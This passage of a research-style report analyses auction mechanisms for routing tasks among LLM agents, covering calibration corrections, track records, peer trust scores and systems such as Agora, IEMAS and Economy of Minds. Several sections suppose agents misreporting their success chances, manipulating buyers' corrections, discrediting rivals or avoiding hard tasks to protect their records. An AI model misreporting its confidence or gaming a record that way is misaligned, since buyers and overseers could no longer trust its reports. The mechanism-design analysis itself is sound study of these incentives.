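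SALE's agents don't state their chance of success, their cost or the payment they would accept, and they gain nothing by winning a task and lose nothing by failing it. Fradkin and Krishnan exclude SALE from their definition of a market for this reason. An agent's plan may reveal something about its ability, but the other agents and a central formula turn that evidence into a forecast. If the agents had owners who profited from each task, the owners could shorten their agents' plans to make the work look cheap and give rivals' plans low scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would still work if they did.

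None of this is a drawback for a company that runs all its own models, because it can ask them for plans, score the plans centrally and save the money without paying anyone. SALE is therefore good evidence that a router should ask models for information beyond the task description, but its support for letting them set prices is weak.

### Where the gains came from

The table separates four possible sources of each gain: bidding, different models or prompts, extra attempts, and better predictions from training, past records or a central assessor.

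| Comparison | Bidding | Diversity | Retries | Better predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketBench: market 29, solo 24 | Not isolated | Likely source, six models against one | Two attempts each, but only the market changed models | None added |
| MarketBench: router 27, market rerun 23 | No gain visible | Same models | Same rule | Router saw reputation summaries |
| MarketBench: market with records 28, rerun 23 | Same rule | Same models | Same rule | Possible source, but within the noise |
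| Krishnan's pilot: market and solo 7.2, hub 6.7 | Not isolated | Likely to have helped on reasoning | Likely to have helped on reasoning | Reputation updates, not isolated |
| RouterBench: auction ahead by 0.03 to 3 points | Not tested, since a router could use the same forecasts | Same models | None in the auction | Likely source |
| News Market: market 73.4%, central agent 48.4% | Not isolated | Same model, specialized prompts | Similar number of steps | Assessor and training, probably important |
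| Omni-MATH: auction 74.8%, central model 72.6% | Not isolated | Same model, several prompts | Nearly equal | Trained value estimates, possible source |
| SALE: 67.3% and 61.1%, largest agent 63.8% and 58.4% | None, agents set no prices | Four model sizes | One full attempt | Scored plans added 2.6 and 1.5 points, past plans 0.9 and 1.2 |

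## Correcting bids with track records and learned estimates

A buyer who has an agent's past results can use them to correct the agent's forecast before comparing bids, or can replace the forecast with the buyer's own estimate. Government purchasers and search engines already run auctions in which they decide how much quality counts.

### Weighting quality in procurement and advertising

Asker and Cantillon (2010) define a scoring auction as one in which the buyer announces how it will rank offers, suppliers bid on every dimension of the product, and the highest score wins. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) studied government contracts where firms bid on price and quality. The score Vp − c is a rule of this type, with the chance of success, p, as the quality.

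Che found that a buyer who can commit to a rule should give quality less weight than it is worth to the buyer. On the hard bug, the premium agent's surplus is $5.10 and the mid-priced agent's is $4.70, so under Porter and colleagues' rule the buyer gains $4.70 and the premium agent gains 40 cents. If the buyer scores and pays as though the repair were worth $9 instead of $10, the scores fall to $4.29 and $4.18. The premium agent still wins, but its profit falls to 11 cents and the buyer gains $4.99. The buyer can't lower the stated value much further, because below about $8.62 the mid-priced agent wins despite its smaller surplus.

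A buyer can hold a firm to a promised quality on delivery. A stated probability is harder to enforce, since one failure doesn't show that a stated 93% chance of success was false. Advertising auctions avoid the problem by not asking the bidder for a probability. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) analyzes the basic design, in which advertisers bid an amount per click and each pays a price that depends on the next bid down. Search engines later ranked ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which was originally their own estimate of the chance of a click. An ad with a $2 bid and a 5% chance of a click is worth 10 cents per display, so it beats an ad with a $3 bid and a 2% chance, which is worth 6 cents. The winner pays $1.20 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won.

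The same design works for repairs. Each agent asks a price b per success, the buyer estimates the agent's probability of success p̂ from its record, and the agent with the highest p̂(V − b) wins. For a success, the winner receives the highest price at which it would still have won. On the ordinary bug, the mid-priced agent asks for its break-even price of 60 cents. It receives 10 − 6.75/0.83 = $1.87 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its expected profit is $1.05, the same as under Porter and colleagues' rule, but it never owes a fine. Asking for the break-even price is still the best strategy, because the agent's own price doesn't affect its payment.

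The drawback is that the agent's private knowledge barely affects the result. Suppose its notes raise its chance of fixing this bug from 83% to 95%. Its surplus rises by $1.20, but its break-even price falls only from 60 to 53 cents, which adds 6 cents to its score. Bad news also has too little effect. The mid-priced agent should leave the bug to the budget agent whenever its own chance is below 72.5%, but at $1.87 per success it profits from taking the bug as long as its chance is above 27%.

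### An agent that states 93% and passes 81%

The buyer can instead correct the stated probability. In Fradkin and Krishnan's tests, Gemini 3 Pro forecast 93% on average and passed 81% of the repairs. On a $10 repair, this 12-point gap overstates its score by $1.20, enough to beat a rival that asks the same price and accurately forecasts 90%. Subtracting 12 points from each of Gemini's forecasts restores the correct ranking on average.

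The correction doesn't show which repairs will fail. Suppose an agent that costs 50 cents per repair states a 93% chance of success on each of 100 repairs and will pass 81 of them. After the correction, the buyer expects an 81% chance of success on every repair, including the 19 that will fail. The agent's expected surplus is then $7.60 per repair, so it wins all 100 against a premium agent whose expected surplus is $6.50. A buyer who could identify the 19 failures would send them to the premium agent and raise the average surplus to $8.93, a gain of $1.33 per repair that correcting the average can't provide.

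Real forecasts vary from task to task, so they might contain more information than this. The table uses Fradkin and Krishnan's published figures, with each model's average error removed from its Brier score. Brier skill is again the improvement over always stating the model's success rate.

| Model | Average forecast minus success rate, in points | Brier skill as stated | Brier skill after correcting the average |
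|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −4.1 | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.3 | −11.1% | −1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −17.4 | −19.5% | −0.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | −13.3 | −11.1% | −0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | −13.9 | −30.5% | −20.1% |

Four of the six models do no better than a constant forecast, even when their average forecast is right. GPT-5-mini does far worse, because its forecasts vary a lot in ways that have little to do with its results.

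A better correction also shrinks the differences between an agent's forecasts:

p̂ = average success rate + k × (stated probability − average stated probability).

The buyer corrects only the average if k is 1, and ignores what the agent says about the particular task if k is 0. A negative figure in the last column means the best k is below one half, so the buyer should treat a 10-point difference between two of Gemini's forecasts as less than 5 points. Shrinking the forecasts stops the buyer from overreacting to them, but it can't add information.

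### When the record is worth protecting

The proofs of truthfulness cover a single auction. If today's report also changes how the buyer treats tomorrow's, an honest report may no longer be the best one. Suppose an agent usually states 93% when its true estimate is 81%, and the buyer has learned to subtract 12 points. If the agent starts stating 81%, the buyer will read this as 69% until the agent's track record reflects the change, so the agent does better by continuing to state 93%.

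An agent can also manipulate the correction by understating its chances of success on cheap tasks. The buyer learns to adjust the agent's forecasts upward, and the agent then overstates its chances on an expensive task. This isn't profitable if the buyer can collect the full fine for a failure, but it may be if the agent can leave without paying.

Records of success give agents a different incentive, which is to avoid difficult work. In the quality-weighted auction above, one percentage point of p̂ is worth about 8 cents to the mid-priced agent on each ordinary bug it wins. Suppose the record covers the last 100 tasks and ignores their difficulty. If the agent takes a hard bug, which it has a 52% chance of fixing, instead of an ordinary one, which it has an 83% chance of fixing, its expected record falls by 0.31 percentage points. This costs it about $2.50 over the next 100 ordinary bugs.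 The agent will therefore refuse a hard bug that offers less than about $2.50 in extra profit, even if it is the best agent for the job.

The buyer can remove the penalty by comparing each result with what it expected on that task. But it then has to predict how hard every task will be, as a central router does.

### Agents without a usable record

A success rate of 81% measured on 25 tasks has a standard error of 8 points. The error falls to 4 points with 100 tasks and 2 points with 400. A new agent therefore has to complete many tasks before its success rate can be estimated precisely, but it may not win those tasks without a track record.

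One solution is to start each newcomer with an assumed record. If the buyer assumes a newcomer has passed 14 of 20 earlier tasks, five successes in a row raise its estimated success rate from 70% to 76%. *IEMAS* offers an optional warm-up, in which the platform sends each agent a few representative conversations before trading begins. *Economy of Minds* sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid the first time it is eligible to act, so it gets to act at least once.

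An old record can mislead when the model or harness changes. Suppose an agent passed 81 of its first 100 tasks, but an update lowers its success rate to 60%. After 20 more tasks, its overall record is still about 77.5%. Counting only the latest 20 tasks excludes the results from before the update, but the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Operators could announce updates, but an operator whose agent had become worse would have a reason not to.

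Operators can also abandon a bad record. If newcomers start at 70%, an agent with a 60% record gains by re-registering under a new name. Starting newcomers lower discourages this but makes it harder for good ones to enter. An entry fee or deposit would make repeated restarts expensive, but would also burden small operators somewhat.

### Asking the other agents

Other agents may have seen a worker's results even when the buyer hasn't. If the buyer combines their opinions with a weighted average, as in the mechanism that Ramchurn and colleagues published in a journal in 2009, its trust in agent j is

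trust in j = Σ w_i × (agent i's estimate of j's chance), where the weights w_i add up to 1.

In their example, a task is worth $1, two agents have no costs, and both agents' estimates carry equal weight. Agent 1 estimates its own chance of success at 60% and agent 2's at 100%. Agent 2 estimates agent 1's chance at 80% and its own at 60%. The averages are 70% for agent 1 and 80% for agent 2, so agent 2 should win the task.

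A simple extension of Porter and colleagues' rule fails here because agent 1 can profit by discrediting agent 2. If agent 1 claims that agent 2 has no chance, agent 2's average drops to 30% and agent 1 wins. The rule excludes agent 1's reports when calculating its charge, so agent 1 pays 60 cents for work worth 70 cents on average and gains 10 cents.

Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by making the losers' payments depend on the winner's result too. With a charge of 60 cents, both agents receive 40 cents if the work succeeds and pay 60 cents if it fails, whichever agent does it. Each expects 20 cents if agent 2 does the work but only 10 cents if agent 1 does, so agent 1 no longer gains by lying.

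These payments can be expensive. If some agents might have only a 30% chance of success, the buyer must cut the charge to 30 cents to keep them willing to take part. It may then pay an average of $1.00 for work worth 80 cents, though a charge that varies with the other agents' reports could reduce the cost. Losing bidders must also accept fines when a competitor fails. With several tasks, the best allocation is computationally hard to find, although the researchers' program solved cases with 50 agents and six tasks within a minute.

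A buyer with access to the other agents' models could also ask them for opinions directly, without paying every bidder according to the result.

### Replacing the agent's estimate

*Agora*, from July 2026, keeps the agents' stated confidence but corrects it before the auction. One correction comes from earlier benchmark results on similar tasks. A second, optional one learns from new results when reliable feedback is available. The platform then computes

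bid = p̂^γ − β × C,

where p̂ is the corrected confidence and C combines the model's price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent γ, which is at most 1, reduces the importance of differences between high probabilities, and β sets the weight on cost.

The correction reduced the calibration error of xAI's Grok 4.1 from 22 points to 2. The table shows its effect on the percentage of correct answers, with β set so low that cost hardly mattered.

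| Benchmark | Single model | Auction without correction | Auction with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA, scientific figures, strict score | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision, visual mathematics | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the last column overstates what the auction contributes. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised the score to 70.0% before any auction. Reaching 71.9% also required giving the second correction feedback on which answers were right, and without that feedback the score was 70.7%. On MuSiQue, another question set, a router that copied the choice made for the most similar past question scored 54.1, while *Agora*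 scored 54.3.

In *Agora*, an agent supplies a number and the platform calculates the bid. The design includes no payment to the agents, so they have no financial reason either to exaggerate or to be accurate.

*IEMAS*, from March 2026, has the platform predict each agent's quality, cost and delay instead of asking agents for forecasts. The platform trains a separate predictor for each agent and updates it after every job. It also records the last prompt each agent handled in a conversation, because an agent that still has the earlier text in memory can continue more cheaply. Agents might otherwise have reported this advantage in their bids. The paper assumes that agents' costs are honest, since the platform can calculate them from token prices, and its proof of truthfulness covers only the clients who request work.

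On CoQA, a set of conversations, *IEMAS* cost an average of 6.9 units, 27% less than the 9.5 units of the cheapest competing router. The headline saving of 35% comes from a comparison with a more expensive router. On QuAC, a similar set, one competitor was slightly cheaper than *IEMAS*.

Gemp and colleagues rely more on the agents' own bidding networks. In the synthetic translation market, each network received a numerical description of the task rather than the central assessor's rating used in the News Market. But a network learns the value of work only from auctions it wins, so an agent that starts with too low an estimate may win too few auctions to correct it.

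*Economy of Minds*, from June 2026, uses each agent's money as its track record. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, and all agents pay rent during training, so even an idle agent can go bankrupt. Replacements include revised versions of bankrupt agents and altered copies of rich ones. A newcomer must outbid its rivals, and its bid then stays fixed, so the bid depends heavily on when the agent joined.

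In mathematics tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the published score of 57.0% came from the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent on the same model. On financial research, the system averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent. Selection over time mattered much more than bidding for each task. Removing the auction lowered the average to 48.0%, while removing the step that revises failed agents lowered it to 26.0%.

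### Training agents to forecast better

Training could improve the forecasts themselves. Suppose an agent always states a 93% chance of success, but its true chance is 95% on half its tasks and 67% on the rest. Learning to state its average of 81% improves its Brier score by 0.014, and learning to tell the two halves apart improves it by another 0.020. A reward based on this score therefore encourages the agent to distinguish between the two kinds of task, which a record of averages can't do.

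There is still little evidence that such training helps before agentic work begins. Hathidara's household agent learned to recognize difficult tasks at the first step, but Yax and colleagues found that their models' confidence stopped tracking accuracy on questions far from the training material. Neither of these 2026 studies tested software repairs. In their 2025 experiments, Barkan and colleagues showed models their past results but did not train the models.

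Developers could also train a language model directly on market profits, which Gemp and colleagues leave for future work. This would reward accurate forecasts of costs as well as success, but the model would get feedback only on tasks it won. A Brier reward can use every task the developer is willing to run.

### How much of the auction remains

The designs differ in what they leave for the agent to report and whether it has money at stake.

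| Design | Source of the success estimate | What the agent supplies | Agent's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | Agent | Probability and cost | Full value of the result, minus a charge |
| Quality-weighted auction | Buyer's records | Price per success | Payment for success |
| Ramchurn and colleagues | All agents' opinions | Cost and opinions | Depends on the winner's result |
| *Agora* | Agent, corrected by the platform | Confidence | None |
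| *IEMAS* | Platform | No forecast | Payment for measured cost |
| Gemp and colleagues | Central rating and the agent's network | Learned bid | Profit from resale |
| *Economy of Minds* | No separate estimate | Condition for acting | Wealth and survival |

The closer k in the correction formula is to zero, the less the agent's statement about the task affects who gets it, and the closer the system is to central routing. If the platform also measures the costs, as *IEMAS* does, it allocates work as a central router would, even if an auction sets the prices. Agents can still decide how much capacity to offer and whether to take part.

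A larger k is justified only if the agent's forecasts add information to the buyer's records and the payment rule lets that information affect the outcome. A quality-weighted price spares the agent fines but hides most of what the agent knows about its chances. Full payment by result lets that knowledge determine who gets the work, provided the agent can afford the losses.
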